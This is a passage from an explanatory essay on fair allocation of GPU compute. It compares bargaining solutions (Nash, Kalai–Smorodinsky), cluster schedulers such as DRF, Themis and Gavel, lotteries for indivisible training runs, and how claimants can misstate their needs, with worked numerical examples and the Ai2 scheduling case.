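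The prices are 2 tokens for a daytime hour and 1 for a night-time hour. North gets more units per token by day, so it buys 75 daytime hours. South gets one unit per token at either time and buys the remaining 25 daytime hours and all 100 night-time hours. North produces 300 units and South 150. The product of their outputs, 45,000, is the largest possible for any division of these hours.

This follows from a 1959 result by Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, who were studying how odds form in horse-race betting. They showed that maximizing the sum of people's log utilities, weighted by their budgets, gives the outcome of such a market. That outcome is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero when budgets are equal, and the weighted version when they are not. If the public programme gave its three claimants budgets in the ratio 3:2:1, they would buy 330, 220 and 110 hours.

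Varian argued in the 1970s that an equal-budget market is a good model of fairness because its outcome is efficient and envy-free. Neither region would prefer the other's hours here, since North would get only 200 units from South's and South would get 150 from North's, no more than it already has. Dworkin's island auction rests on the same idea, which offers a justification for the Nash shares that does not depend on threats. Everyone gets the same purchasing power, and those who want popular hours pay for them.

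The product rule's match with the market depends on each claimant's utility doubling when its hours double. The match fails, for example, for the developer with its own machine. With equal budgets, the developer would buy 220 hours whatever else it produced, but maximizing the product of total outputs would give it 180. An allocator who favors the product rule because it matches the market should use the market in such cases. Indivisible hardware, such as a single large machine, raises further problems for both the market and the product rule.

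### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single solution for two parties. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance and replaced the independence axiom with monotonicity. Suppose the possible agreements change so that, whatever utility one party demands, the other can reach at least as much as before. Monotonicity requires that the other party not end up with less.

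The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose two groups, North and South, share a machine. Either could finish 100 experiments a day if it had the machine to itself. Running together, they can finish 75 each, or any mixture of these three outcomes. The Nash solution is 75 each. An upgrade then makes it possible for North to finish 100 while South finishes 70. For any number of experiments North finishes, South can now finish at least as many as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to 100 for North and 70 for South, because the product of their outputs rises from 5,625 to 7,000. South finishes five fewer experiments a day than before, so it has reason to vote against the upgrade.

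The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Let Mᵢ be the most that party *i* could get without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. The rule finds the largest *k* for which

(uᵢ − zᵢ)/(Mᵢ − zᵢ) = k

for everyone. After the upgrade each group could still reach 100 at most, so the rule gives both about 77 experiments, and both gain two.

In return, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lets unchosen options affect the division. In the first cluster, North could finish up to 200 experiments a day and South up to 50, and both rules give them 100 and 25, half of each group's maximum. If South has data for only 30 experiments a day, the Nash solution doesn't change, because South wasn't going to finish more than 25. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, North now gets 125 and South 18.75. North can argue that the old division would give South 83% of its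 new maximum and North only half of its own. South can reply that it has lost a quarter of its experiments because of a limit it never reached. Both complaints seem reasonable, which is why the independence axiom is still disputed.

In the 150-hour variant of the public programme, the two rules give very different allocations. The Nash solution gives the evaluation team all 150 hours it can use, and the developer and the university group 255 each. The largest possible outputs are 1,980 units for the developer, 1,320 for the university group and 150 for the team. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each of them about 45% of its maximum, which takes 296 hours for the developer, 296 for the university group and 67 for the team.

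If each claimant claims all the hours it could use (660, 660 and 150), the Nash division matches the equal awards rule for claims, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky division matches the proportional rule. This counts against Kalai–Smorodinsky for compute, since a team with a small job gets less than half of what it needs only because the others could have used the whole machine. Monotonicity matters more where the claimants must approve upgrades, because it removes one reason to block an upgrade.

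Roth showed in 1979 that no rule satisfies Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms for all problems with three or more parties, a result included in the collection *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games*. The Kalai-Smorodinsky formula still uses every hour in the 150-hour variant, but in other cases it can leave some unused.

### Whether bargaining power can be fair

In 1954 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave a lecture, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, about two neighbours who disturb each other's music. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each would like to play alone. The important difference is that Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Braithwaite recommended that Matthew play on 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke plays.

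Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that Matthew gets more evenings only because the noise bothers him less. To make the problem more obvious, he supposed that Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it is then fair for Matthew to drum whenever he likes. "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote. He did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as an account of how amoral egoists would behave.

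Braithwaite used his own solution instead of Nash's, but the objection applies even more strongly to Nash's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the neighbours' payoffs for each combination:

| Who plays | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Luke alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/9 |

If both neighbours play whenever they fail to agree, the Nash solution lets Luke play on one evening in 14. If neither plays when they fail to agree, he plays on 13 evenings in 42, more than four times as often, although their tastes have not changed.

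Disputes over compute have the same structure. Suppose the developer's outside option is worth 180 units, as before, and the university group could produce 120 units on a machine it rents elsewhere. The Nash shares are 240 hours for the developer, 240 for the university group and 180 for the team. If the developer then buys the rented machine and locks the university group out, the shares become 260, 200 and 200. The developer gains 20 hours by removing the university group's outside option, without making the programme any more productive.

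David Gauthier and Ken Binmore both based theories of justice on bargaining. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that a society's rules should be ones that each member has reason to accept and keep. An agreement that leaves someone worse off than they would be without it fails that test. His solution compares each party's gain with the most that party could have gained, and with two parties it matches Kalai–Smorodinsky. He also excluded from the legitimate starting point any advantage that a party got by making others worse off. The developer could therefore count its own savings, but it couldn't profit from having locked the university group out.

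Binmore put more weight on stability. Nobody stands outside a society to enforce its basic rules, so they have to be rules that people will follow given what everyone else does. He saw fairness as a set of customs that evolved to help people choose among stable sets of rules. On this view, a theory of justice that ignores power altogether describes arrangements that won't last.

Brian Skyrms's simulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, give the evolutionary idea some support. Pairs of agents each demand a third, a half or two-thirds of a good, and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Strategies that do well become more common. From most random starting points, everyone ends up demanding half. When agents are slightly more likely than chance to meet others with the same strategy, every run shown ends that way. But all of Skyrms's agents have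 the same alternatives, so while the simulations show how equals might come to share equally, we can't infer from them what a powerful developer owes a small laboratory.

Rawls and the bargaining theorists are partly answering different questions. A pianist who refuses a bad deal has to put up with the trumpet playing, so Gauthier and Binmore are right that an agreement has to offer each party something, but that doesn't mean the stronger party deserves the extra share. In 2018, Michael Moehler proposed a compromise that adds a minimum threshold to the Nash solution. If the public programme guaranteed every claimant 300 units, the team would need 300 hours, and the other two would share the remaining 360 equally.

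### Starting from a fair baseline

An allocator can also keep Nash's formula but replace the disagreement point. Rawls's later work suggests replacing it with an equal division. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, discusses passages in which Rawls measures the benefits of cooperation from this baseline rather than from people's present situations, which partly reflect luck and past injustice. Rawls also held that a fair agreement on basic principles must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

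In the cluster with daytime and night-time hours, an equal split gives each group 50 hours of each kind, which yields 250 units for North and 150 for South. Both can do better by trading, since North values daytime hours more. Using (250, 150) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives North 68.75 daytime hours and South the rest of the day and the whole night. North then produces 275 units and South 162.5, gains of 10% and about 8%, whereas the equal-budget market left South at 150 and gave North the whole benefit of the trade. Neither group can improve its share under the Nash solution by finding another machine.

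As with maximin, appealing to Rawls does little to justify a rule for a university's timetable, so the equal baseline has to rest on the argument that no group has a better prior claim to the hours than another. If North had paid for two-thirds of the cluster, giving it a baseline of two-thirds of the hours would be easier to defend. Choosing a baseline therefore reopens the dispute about what gives a group a claim.

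A party may also leave under a fair baseline if its real alternative is better. Suppose the developer could produce 900 units elsewhere. Equal shares of the public programme would give it only 660 units, so it would leave. The ordinary Nash solution would keep it by giving it 420 hours and the others 120 each. But the university group and the team would get 330 hours each if the developer left, so they would do better to let it go.

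Nash's model obscures this because it assumes that one party's refusal leaves everyone at the disagreement point. That assumption fits the two neighbours and companies pooling their own chips, where each party can withhold something the others need, but it doesn't fit applicants to a public programme, who can withhold only their applications.

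## Mixed hardware and jobs that cannot be split

The rules so far divided compute in a single unit, the GPU-hour. But jobs also need memory and network bandwidth, and a group with plenty of GPU-hours but too little memory can't use them all. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) reports that Hadoop and Dryad, two of the most widely used cluster frameworks, handled this by dividing a cluster into "slots" with fixed amounts of each resource and sharing out the slots. This wastes a lot of capacity when jobs have different needs, because a job that needs much memory and little processing has to take several slots and leave most of their processors idle.

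### Dominant Resource Fairness

Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed a rule (DRF for short) that divides several resources at once. It assumes that each claimant needs them in fixed proportions, so that extra memory is useless without the chips to go with it. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each claimant, work out what fraction of the cluster's total supply of each resource one task needs.
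2. Find the resource with the largest fraction. This is the claimant's dominant resource.
3. Raise all the claimants' shares of their dominant resources together, with the other resources in proportion, until a resource that they need runs out.

Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, illustrate the rule with three claimants whose needs are (1, 2/5), (1, 1/5) and (1/5, 1). To make this concrete, let the resources be 110 chips and 220 terabytes of memory, and let the claimants be the developer, the university group and the evaluation team. For every 10% of the chips, the developer needs 4% of the memory and the university group 2%. The team needs 10% of the memory for every 2% of the chips. If each gets a share *x* of its dominant resource, they use

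x + x + x/5 = 11x/5

of the chips and 2x/5 + x/5 + x = 8x/5 of the memory. The chips run out first, when *x* is 5/11, or about 45%. The table compares this division with the proportionally fair one, which maximizes the product of the three shares.

| Claimant | DRF | Dominant share | Proportional fairness | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50 chips, 40 TB | 45% | 45 chips, 36 TB | 41% |
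| University group | 50 chips, 20 TB | 45% | 49 chips, 19 TB | 44% |
| Evaluation team | 10 chips, 100 TB | 45% | 16 chips, 165 TB | 75% |

DRF has four properties that engineers usually want:

- Sharing incentive: each claimant does at least as well as with an equal slice of everything, which here would give it only 33% of its dominant resource.
- Envy-freeness: nobody would prefer another's allocation.
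- Pareto efficiency: all three need chips, and no chips are left.
- Strategyproofness: no claimant can gain by misreporting its needs, although this guarantee has a price in total output.

In effect, DRF applies maximin, measuring how well off each claimant is by its dominant share. It therefore treats 45% of the memory as equal to 45% of the chips, even if the chips cost ten times as much.

It also leaves 60 terabytes of memory idle. The team could use 10 terabytes with each extra chip, but DRF doesn't allocate it more chips because its memory share already equals the others' chip shares. Proportional fairness moves about six chips to the team, which raises the team's output by 65% and lowers the developer's by 10% and the university group's by 3%.

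Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance through Proportional Fairness*, object that a resource that isn't scarce can determine how DRF divides one that is. Like DRF, proportional fairness provides the sharing incentive, and in their simulations with random job arrivals, it balanced efficiency and fairness better. It isn't strategyproof, but they thought this mattered little because a user who doesn't know what other jobs need can easily lose by lying. Proportional fairness seems the better choice when the operator can measure what jobs use, and DRF when it has to rely on what users report.

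### Chips of different speeds

A job needs both chips and memory to run, which makes them complements, but old and new chips are substitutes because a job can run on either, though more slowly on old ones. Mo, Xu and Lau (2024) argue in *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* that this difference makes DRF unsuitable for dividing chips of several generations.

How much faster one chip is than another depends on the job. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2020) found in *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads* that Nvidia's V100 chip trained one image-recognition model nearly ten times as fast as the older K80, but a game-playing model only twice as fast. Giving one job a V100 and another a K80 for the same number of hours would therefore give them equal chip-hours but not equally fast hardware.

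Mo and colleagues use an example with three users, one slow chip and one fast chip. Each user gets 1 unit of output from the slow chip, while the fast chip gives them 2, 3 and 4 units respectively.

| Division | First user | Second user | Third user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each chip for everyone | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| Equal thirds, then trading (the Gandiva-fair scheduler) | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.76 | 4.35 |
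| Same percentage gain over equal thirds (Gavel, by Narayanan and colleagues) | 1.09 | 1.44 | 1.80 | 4.33 |
| Slow chip to the first user, half the fast chip to each of the others | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 |

Under both Gandiva-fair and Gavel, the third user envies the second. Mo and colleagues prefer the last division, which has the largest total output and in which no user envies another. It is also the Nash division, because its product of outputs, 3, is the largest possible. In an equal-budget market, the fast chip would cost 2 tokens and the slow one 1, and three users with 1 token each would buy these same shares.

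But the first user gains nothing over equal thirds and might reasonably insist on Gandiva-fair's trades, which would give it 18% more. When Mo and colleagues tested their own scheduler, OEF, on 24 chips, it raised total training speed by up to 32% compared with earlier schedulers.

### Themis and equal slowdown

A scheduler can also use each job's finish time instead of its share of hardware. *THEMIS* (Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues, 2019) starts from the complaints of operators of large GPU clusters. One said that users became so frustrated with waiting that some groups bought their own hardware.

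Existing rules suited jobs made of short tasks. DRF gives newly freed chips to whoever has the smallest share, which works well if chips become free every few minutes. In the company records that Mahajan and colleagues studied, the median training task took 3.75 GPU-hours, so a newcomer could wait a long time. DRF also ignores where the chips are. If two jobs each need four chips and the cluster has two four-chip machines, giving each job two chips on each machine satisfies DRF, even though some models train much faster when all their chips are on one machine.

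Themis uses the ratio

ρ = T_shared / T_alone,

where T_shared is the time a job takes on the shared cluster, including any waiting, and T_alone is the time it would take on its own 1/N of the cluster when *N* users are competing. The sharing incentive holds for a job if ρ is at most 1. Suppose four users share 16 chips and one has 10,000 GPU-seconds of work. On a quarter of the cluster, the work would take 2,500 seconds. If Themis gives this user two chips, the work takes 5,000 seconds and ρ is 2. With four chips ρ is 1, and with eight it is 0.5.

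Themis lends chips for a limited time and auctions them again when the loan ends. Only the users with the worst ratios may bid, which is a form of maximin. Each bidder reports the ρ it would reach with each possible set of chips, and Themis then finds the division with the largest Nash product, which here is the product of the bidders' 1/ρ values. To discourage lying, Themis holds back part of what each winner would get and gives these leftovers at random to users outside the auction.

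On a test cluster of 64 K80 chips, the worst ratio under Themis was 1.75 to 3.25 times better than under four other schedulers. Short jobs benefited most. Compared with Tiresias, a scheduler that equalizes GPU time, Themis cut one short job's ratio from about 1.9 to 1.2, while a long job's rose from 0.9 to 1. An extra hour of waiting hardly changes the ratio of a job that takes days. The short job still finished later than it would have on its own slice, so Themis came closer to meeting the sharing incentive but did not fully meet it.

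Later schedulers have changed much of Themis, which is now seven years old. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that it ignored differences between chip types, and rewrote its ratio to include each job's speed on each type. Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shockwave* that it also did not account for jobs that speed up as they run. Themis greatly overestimated one such job's running time because the job started slowly, and so gave it low priority. The job took about twice as long as its fair finishing time.

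Shockwave predicts these changes and plans 30 to 60 minutes ahead. It gives every job an equal budget in a market that runs over many rounds, which maximizes the Nash product over time instead of at each moment. On 32 chips, it finished the workload 1.3 times faster than earlier fair schedulers and roughly halved unfairness.

Newer work relies even more on prediction. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a cluster where short jobs made up 62% of submissions but only 11% of GPU-hours. Under first come, first served, their median wait was 47 minutes, longer than most of them took to run. Since 78% of users kept submitting similar jobs, a scheduler could estimate running times and run the short jobs first. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (Mamirov, 2025) compared simple fixed rules with schedulers that weigh several goals at once. Under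 the fixed rules, as many as 156 jobs waited more than half an hour, compared with 12 under the best multi-goal scheduler.

### Two runs that each need 800 chips

All these methods work best when half the chips can do half the work. Suppose instead that the developer and the university group share a cluster of 1,000 chips, and each wants to train a model that needs 800 at once. An equal split gives each of them 500 chips, so neither can train its model.

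If a finished model counts as 1 for its owner, the only possible outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Someone gets zero in all three, so maximin and the Nash product rank them equally. Leximin and the utilitarian rule rank (0, 0) last, but they don't determine which run should go ahead.

Parkes and colleagues proved that this difficulty is general. If two claimants each need slightly more than half of a resource, no rule can be both Pareto efficient and strategyproof while guaranteeing the sharing incentive. Their rule, SequentialMinMax, is Pareto efficient and provides the sharing incentive, but it is not strategyproof. It allocates resources for one task at a time, choosing the claimant that keeps the largest dominant share in the cluster as small as possible. One claimant may still envy another, but the envy disappears if the resources for one of the envious claimant's tasks are removed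 from the other's allocation.

These guarantees can be weak when one task is very large. Suppose North and South share ten servers. North finishes one experiment a day on each server, and South has training runs that each need eight servers for a day. SequentialMinMax gives the first three servers to North, one at a time, because one server is a smaller step than eight. South's run then no longer fits, and North gets all ten. The sharing incentive still holds because South couldn't have used an equal share of five servers either.

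Real schedulers can make the same mistake. Narayanan and colleagues describe a job that needs all eight chips in a cluster when only four are free. The job may never start if the scheduler keeps giving free chips to smaller jobs, but holding the four chips until the rest are free leaves them idle.

### Turns, reservations and lotteries

Narayanan and colleagues solved this by having jobs take turns on the chips. Their scheduler, Gavel, reassigns all the chips every six minutes, and a job that misses a round gets higher priority in the next. Pausing a job means saving the partly trained model and reloading it later, so very short rounds waste time.

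Short turns can also delay one group without helping the other. Suppose each of the 800-chip runs takes ten days. If the groups alternate day by day, the developer finishes on day 19 and the university group on day 20. If the developer goes first, it finishes on day 10, and the university group still finishes on day 20. In practice, Themis estimates T_alone as the time on the whole cluster multiplied by the number of users. That is 20 days here, so both schedules pass its test. Alternating makes more sense when each group has many short runs or can use a half-trained model.

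A reservation guarantees a large run its chips from a certain time. Suppose five 200-chip jobs fill the cluster, and one ends every six hours. To collect 800 chips, the scheduler has to wait for four jobs to end, and by then the chips from the first three jobs have been idle for 18, 12 and 6 hours, a total of 7,200 GPU-hours. The scheduler can use much of this idle time for jobs short enough to finish before the reservation starts, if it can predict how long they will take.

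When only one run can ever go ahead, perhaps because the cluster is available for just ten days, the groups can draw lots. If the developer wins with probability *p*, the expected utilities are

(p, 1 − p).

Without the lottery, the only possible outcomes were three separate points. With it, the groups can reach every point on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and allowing some chance that neither runs adds the triangle below the line. This makes the set convex, as Nash's theorem requires. The product of the two groups' utilities, p(1 − p), is largest when *p* is 1/2, so the Nash solution is a fair coin toss. On Nash's measure of utility, a 50% chance of a model is worth exactly half as much as a certain one.

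A lottery can be better even when an equal split has some value. Suppose each group could use 500 chips to train a smaller model worth 0.3 times as much as the full one. Splitting the cluster would give each group 0.3, while a coin flip for the whole cluster would give each an expected 0.5. The split is better only if the smaller model is worth more than half as much as the full one.

The coin toss gives both groups a fair chance, but it leaves one with a model and the other with nothing. If the programme tossed again every quarter, the university group would have a one-in-sixteen chance of losing four times in a row. The programme can prevent this by tossing once and then alternating.

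### Dividing whole machines

Lotteries are less necessary when the programme has many smaller items to give out, such as whole servers. When items can't be split, an envy-free division may not exist. If two groups want the only server, for example, one of them gets nothing. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) proves that the division with the largest product of utilities is Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one item. This means that if one claimant envies another, removing a single item from the other's bundle ends the envy.

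Suppose North and South are dividing one new server and four old ones. The new server is worth 7 to North and 4 to South, and each old server is worth 2 to both. Giving North the new server and South the four old ones yields the largest product of their values, 7 × 8 = 56. North would rather have the four old servers, which are worth 8 to it, but it prefers the new server to three old ones, which are worth 6.

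To see why this always works, suppose that North still envied South whichever single server we removed from South's bundle. Take the server in South's bundle that is worth least to South relative to its worth to North, and move it to North. Let *a* be the fraction of South's old bundle that this server made up, by South's values, and let *b* be the fraction of North's new bundle that it makes up, by North's values. The move multiplies the product by

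(1 − a)/(1 − b).

The server was chosen so that *a* is at most the server's share of the value of South's old bundle, as measured by North. North values its own new bundle less than South's old one, so *b* is larger than that share. Therefore *a* is smaller than *b* and the product rises, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as large as possible.

*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) showed that essentially no other rule that maximizes a function of the claimants' utilities can match this, even if we allow the removal of any fixed number of items. Maximin is one rule that fails. Suppose the developer gets 3 units from each of 40 identical servers and the evaluation team gets 1. Maximin gives the developer 10 servers and the team 30, so the developer envies the team until we remove 20 of the team's servers. That number grows with the total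 number of servers. The Nash rule gives each claimant 20 servers.

*Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) notes that finding the largest product is NP-hard, so it can take impractically long when there are many items. A more serious limitation for training runs is that the theorem assumes additive values, where a bundle is worth the sum of its items. South's run on eight of the ten servers breaks this assumption, since seven servers are worth nothing to South and the eighth is worth a whole run. The proof fails because moving one server may add nothing to the recipient's utility. *Compatibility of Fairness and Nash Welfare under Subadditive Valuations* (2024) extends part of the result to items that are worth less together than separately, but the servers for a run with a minimum size are worth more together.

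The largest product now comes from giving South eight servers and North two. North finishes two experiments but would have finished eight with South's servers, so we would have to remove six servers from South's share to end North's envy. The only other efficient division gives North all ten. South would then still envy North after we removed one server, because nine are enough for South's run. So no division in this example is both efficient and envy-free up to one server.

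Taking turns solves the problem. South can have its eight servers on a fraction *p* of days, with North using the other two on those days and all ten on the rest. North then averages 10 − 8p experiments a day and South averages *p* runs a day. The product p(10 − 8p) is largest when *p* is 5/8, so South trains on five days out of eight and North averages five experiments a day. Neither has reason to envy the other. North would still average five experiments a day if it had South's servers on South's days, and South would get only three runs every eight days on North's schedule, instead of five.

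## When claimants misstate their needs

To apply any of these rules, a programme needs facts that the claimants know better than it does: how much they produce per hour, how many hours they could use, and what they would do on their own. Claimants can often get more hours by misstating these facts.

### A different lie for each rule

Under maximin, it pays to look unproductive. The developer in the 660-hour example really produces 3 units per GPU-hour. If it reports 1, the programme calculates that bringing all three claimants to *t* units takes

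t + t/2 + t = 2.5t

hours, and it stops at 264 units. The developer gets 264 hours instead of 120 and actually produces 792 units with them, while the university group and the evaluation team drop from 360 units to 264.

Under the rules for claims, the developer would inflate its request instead, say from 600 hours to 1,280. Under the Nash solution, it would exaggerate its outside option, say by claiming it could produce 360 units elsewhere when it could produce only 180. The table gives each claimant's hours before and after the developer's lie.

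| Rule | Developer | University group | Evaluation team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 120 → 264 | 180 → 132 | 360 → 264 |
| Proportional | 300 → 422 | 200 → 132 | 160 → 106 |
| Equal losses | 380 → 660 | 180 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Equal awards | 220 → 220 | 220 → 220 | 220 → 220 |
| Nash | 260 → 300 | 200 → 180 | 200 → 180 |

Equal losses does worst, because one absurd request wipes out everybody else. Equal awards is immune. A claimant who gets less than it asked for receives the common amount, which doesn't rise when it asks for more, and a claimant who already gets its full request could only add hours it has no use for. (It can still gain by registering as two organizations.)

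The developer could get the same 300 hours from the Nash solution by reporting its outside option truthfully but understating its output. If it reports 1.5 units per hour instead of 3, the programme will calculate that it needs 120 hours, not 60, to match the 180 units it could produce elsewhere. Either bluff could backfire, because the other two claimants do better if the developer leaves. If the programme lets it leave, the developer produces 180 units instead of the 780 it would have produced by being honest.

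When all the claimants report whatever gets them the most hours, maximin and proportional division both split the hours equally, although they gave very different answers earlier. Suppose the programme rejects any reported output below 1 unit per hour. Under maximin, the developer and the university group both report 1, which is already the evaluation team's true figure, so each of the three gets 220 hours. Suppose the programme also rejects requests for more than the 660 hours available. Under proportional division, all three request 660 and again get 220 each.

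### Exaggeration in Nash bargaining

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved a similar result for two parties who use the Nash solution to divide a single good. Both parties want more of the good, but each can misreport how quickly its utility levels off as it gets more. They may report any concave utility, meaning that each extra unit adds no more than the one before.

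Suppose two groups, North and South, divide 200 identical GPU-hours and get nothing if they disagree. Each group's true utility grows with the square root of its hours. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives them 100 hours each. If only South lies, reporting that its utility grows in proportion to its hours, the Nash solution maximizes √n × s, where *n* and *s* are North's and South's hours. South then gets 133 hours and North gets 67. If North tells the same lie, they return to 100 each. Each group therefore gains by lying whether or not the other does.

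The lie works because the curve on Nash's measure of utility reflects a party's willingness to take risks. A group with square-root utility would be as happy with a certain 50 hours as with a coin toss for all 200 or nothing. It has a lot to lose if the talks fail, so the Nash solution gives it less. Each party therefore does best to report the straightest curve it is allowed, and the result is an equal division.

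Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that when two parties dividing several goods misreport their utilities, the outcome of an equal-budget market is one of the possible equilibria, where neither party can gain by changing its report alone. In the cluster with daytime and night-time hours, two lying groups could therefore still arrive at the 300 and 150 units that the market gave them. But neither group has a lie that is best whatever the other does, so each would have to guess the other's report.

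Neither result covers invented outside options. A developer that understates the curvature of its utility can go no further than reporting a linear one, but it can always claim a better offer from someone else.

### What went wrong at Ai2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, ran into these problems on its own machines. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, its October 2026 post, describes how about 150 researchers shared thousands of GPUs. At any moment, their outstanding requests were for two to three times as many GPUs as Ai2 had.

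The old scheduler ran jobs by priority. Researchers could also protect a job from preemption (being stopped to make room for another job), up to a limit on each team's protected GPUs. Marking a job as high priority carried no penalty, and eventually only jobs marked HIGH got any GPU time.

Researchers also ran idle jobs on GPUs to keep a machine available for debugging. This wasn't unreasonable, since a new debugging job could wait for hours. Most of the time that on-call engineers spent on support tickets went to persuading people to shut down protected jobs on faulty machines.

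Ai2 first tightened control over priorities, then gave important projects their own GPUs. That ended the competition but left GPUs idle, because teams are ready to train at different times.

The new system gives each project a share of GPU *time* instead. Managers divide the time among programmes, then among the projects within them. In Ai2's illustration, a programme with 70% of a cluster gives half of that to one project, which can then count on 35% of the cluster however many others are queuing. A job is protected only if it draws on its project's budget, and only for a minimum running time. A fair-share scheduler decides which job runs next. Researchers can still occupy GPUs with a job that does nothing, but it now uses up their own team's hours.

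박정환's Korean summary of the post, *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), gives the results of a 30-day trial. Teams received 98% of the GPU time managers had promised them, and the worst-served of 15 allocations received 90%. The 90th-percentile wait for debugging jobs fell from two hours to 30 seconds. Repairs needing human intervention fell by 74%, because jobs now leave a faulty machine automatically once their minimum time is up.

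The share of GPU time assigned to jobs was 98% both before and after, because this measure counts jobs that hold GPUs without using them the same as jobs that do real work.

Interactive sessions are worse off because they now have at most eight hours of protection, and large jobs still wait a long time because the free GPUs are scattered. Ai2 also changed the budgets, the queue and the preemption rule together, so it's hard to tell which change helped most. Project leaders can still oversell their projects when managers set the budgets, but managers can then compare the projects side by side, which is a better way to weigh competing claims than a queue of jobs all marked HIGH.

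### What honesty costs

Ideally the programme would use a rule under which nobody gains by lying and the compute goes to its best use. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, cite a discouraging theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980. Suppose a rule chooses once among three or more allocations, without payments, and the claimants may have any preferences over them. If the rule is strategyproof and always Pareto efficient, it must be a "random dictatorship", which draws a claimant by lot and picks that claimant's favourite allocation. Here, that would mean giving all 660 GPU-hours to one claimant chosen at random.

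A rule can avoid the theorem's conclusion if claimants' preferences are simpler than the theorem assumes. Equal awards works because each claimant wants more hours only up to some limit. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) works because each claimant needs its resources in fixed proportions.

A milder version of the problem returns on clusters with chips of different speeds. Mo and colleagues proved that a rule can't be strategyproof if it achieves the largest total output possible without envy, or the largest that the sharing incentive permits. Their example has two users, one slow chip and one fast chip. The slow chip gives each user 1 unit of output, while the fast chip gives the first user 2 units and the second user 5.

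The most productive envy-free division gives the first user the slow chip and a quarter of the fast one, for 1.5 units, and the second user the rest, for 3.75. The first user would also get 1.5 units from the second user's share, so it has just enough to avoid envy. But the rule calculates that amount from what the first user reports. If the first user claims that the fast chip gives it 4 units rather than 2, it must receive three-eighths of that chip for the division to appear envy-free. Its real output rises to 1.75 units, and the total falls from 5.25 to 4.875. If the second user starts exaggerating as well, each user ends up with half of each chip, which gives the first user 1.5 units again and the second only 3.

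For cases where users may cheat, Mo and colleagues offer a version of their scheduler that gives every user the same output, which here is 2.14 units each. The total is then 4.29, less than the 4.5 that the two users would produce if each had half of each chip.

Even this version protects only against users who exaggerate their speeds, which is how Mo and colleagues define strategyproofness. A user can still gain by underreporting, as the developer did under maximin. If the first user reports a speed of 1.5 for the fast chip instead of 2, the scheduler gives it 62% of that chip instead of 57%, and the user produces 2.23 units.

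Lou and Luo measure how much output is lost in general when a rule must keep claimants honest. They compare it with the best division that provides the sharing incentive and leaves nobody envious. In the earlier example with 110 chips and 220 terabytes of memory, the three dominant shares add up to 136% under DRF and 161% under the best fair division, where the developer has 33%, the university group 51% and the evaluation team 76%.

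When there are only two resources, such as chips and memory, the loss from using a strategyproof rule can be small. Lou and Luo construct such a rule for *n* claimants, under which the best fair total is at most 1 + 1/n times what the rule achieves. With 20 claimants, the best fair division is at most 5% better. The rule starts from the best division and corrects it so that no single claimant can gain by shifting the balance between the two resources. One claimant among many can't shift it far, so it is plausible that a small correction is enough.

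Adding a third resource, such as network bandwidth, changes the answer. With *m* resources, where *m* is at least three, every strategyproof rule that provides the sharing incentive can fall short of the best fair total by a factor of *m*, even if the rule draws lots. In the worst case, such a rule loses two-thirds of the output on a cluster that divides chips, memory and bandwidth. Another team proved the three-resource case at about the same time, and both teams used AI to develop their proofs.

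Worst cases may be rare, and DRF's worst case is also a factor of *m*. Based on this guarantee alone, an operator dividing three resources who needs honest reports might as well use DRF.

### Holding back part of each share

The computer scientists Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel found a way to get honest reports for something close to the Nash solution, though at a price. Their Partial Allocation mechanism works out the Nash division and then gives each claimant only part of its share. The fraction that a claimant keeps is

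(product of the others' utilities in the Nash division) / (product of their utilities if the claimant had never applied).

In the cluster with daytime and night-time hours, North gets 4 units from a daytime hour and South gets 2, while both get 1 from a night-time hour. The Nash division gives North 300 units and South 150. If South falsely claims that a daytime hour is worth 3 units to it, it gets 33 daytime hours instead of 25 and keeps all the night-time hours. South's actual output rises to 167 units, and North's falls to 267.

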